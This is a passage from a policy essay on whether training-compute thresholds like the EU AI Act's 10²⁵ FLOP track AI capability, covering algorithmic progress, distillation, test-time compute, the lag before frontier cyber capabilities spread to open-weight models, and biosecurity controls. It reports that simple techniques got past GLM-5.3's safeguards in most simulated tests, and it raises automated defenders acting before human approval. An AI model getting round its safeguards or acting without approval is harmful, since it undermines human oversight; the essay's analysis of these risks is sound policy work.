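Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is convenient for regulators because developers can calculate it before a run begins, but it becomes a less reliable indicator of capability every year.

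According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 and scores 126 on the Capabilities Index, while Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scores 148. If these estimates are about right, a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers GPT-4 but misses Kimi K2.5, the more capable model. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a rule meant to cover every model as capable as a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2023 would have needed a threshold of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by 2026.

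Distillation adds to the problem, because the student's training total doesn't include the compute that trained its teacher unless the law says it must.

Test-time compute lets a model gain capability after the regulator has counted its training compute. Suppose a developer stops training at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. By Ord's rule of thumb, a customer who gives the model ten times the usual number of tokens gets the performance of a model trained with five times the compute, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Performance plateaus on some tasks, which limits this gain, but a regulator can't know in advance which tasks. Testing the finished model at large token budgets would catch much of what the threshold misses, though tests come later and cost more than calculating training compute.

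A threshold is still useful. Pilz and colleagues expect the companies with the largest budgets to discover most dangerous capabilities first, so a rule that covers those companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The rule can require them to test their models and report the results to the government, but it can't stop others from gaining the same capabilities later. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that governments may then have to regulate data, algorithms and research as well. Such rules would affect far more people than rules on chips.

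### What defenders can do with the time

People with early access to a dangerous capability can prepare before it spreads. The best-documented case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic released it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Its weights were public, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

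Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits if its own cautious release looks wise. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Barry's figure for the lag, 6 to 7 months, is close to the one from Fasano and colleagues.

Five months was enough to find thousands of security holes, but each hole stays open until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. A bank may install a fix within days, while a hospital may never get one for a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software. A general release would also have shortened the time to prepare, because attackers could have started looking for ways around the closed model's safeguards on the first day.

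Defenders keep some advantages after the lag ends. The performance effect gives the leading companies a better model than the one that has spread, and they can run many more copies of it. Pilz and colleagues point out that the advantage in copies lasts even when models approach a performance ceiling. It could be decisive in software, since a defender who finds a vulnerability first can fix it for every user. But the defender needs permission to work on other people's networks, and may have to act before a human can give approval.

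If the leading companies stopped development because a capability seemed too dangerous, other developers would still gain access to it. These followers are four to seven months behind, so a pause by the leaders alone would not keep the capability from them for much longer than that. A longer pause would require the followers' agreement or control over their chips.

Biology may favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some of the relevant tools also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so a compute threshold set for language models would miss it. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling what an attacker needs besides knowledge, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting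 laboratory equipment. Such controls can work after the knowledge has spread, but a government that waits until a dangerous model appears would have a few months to set them up.
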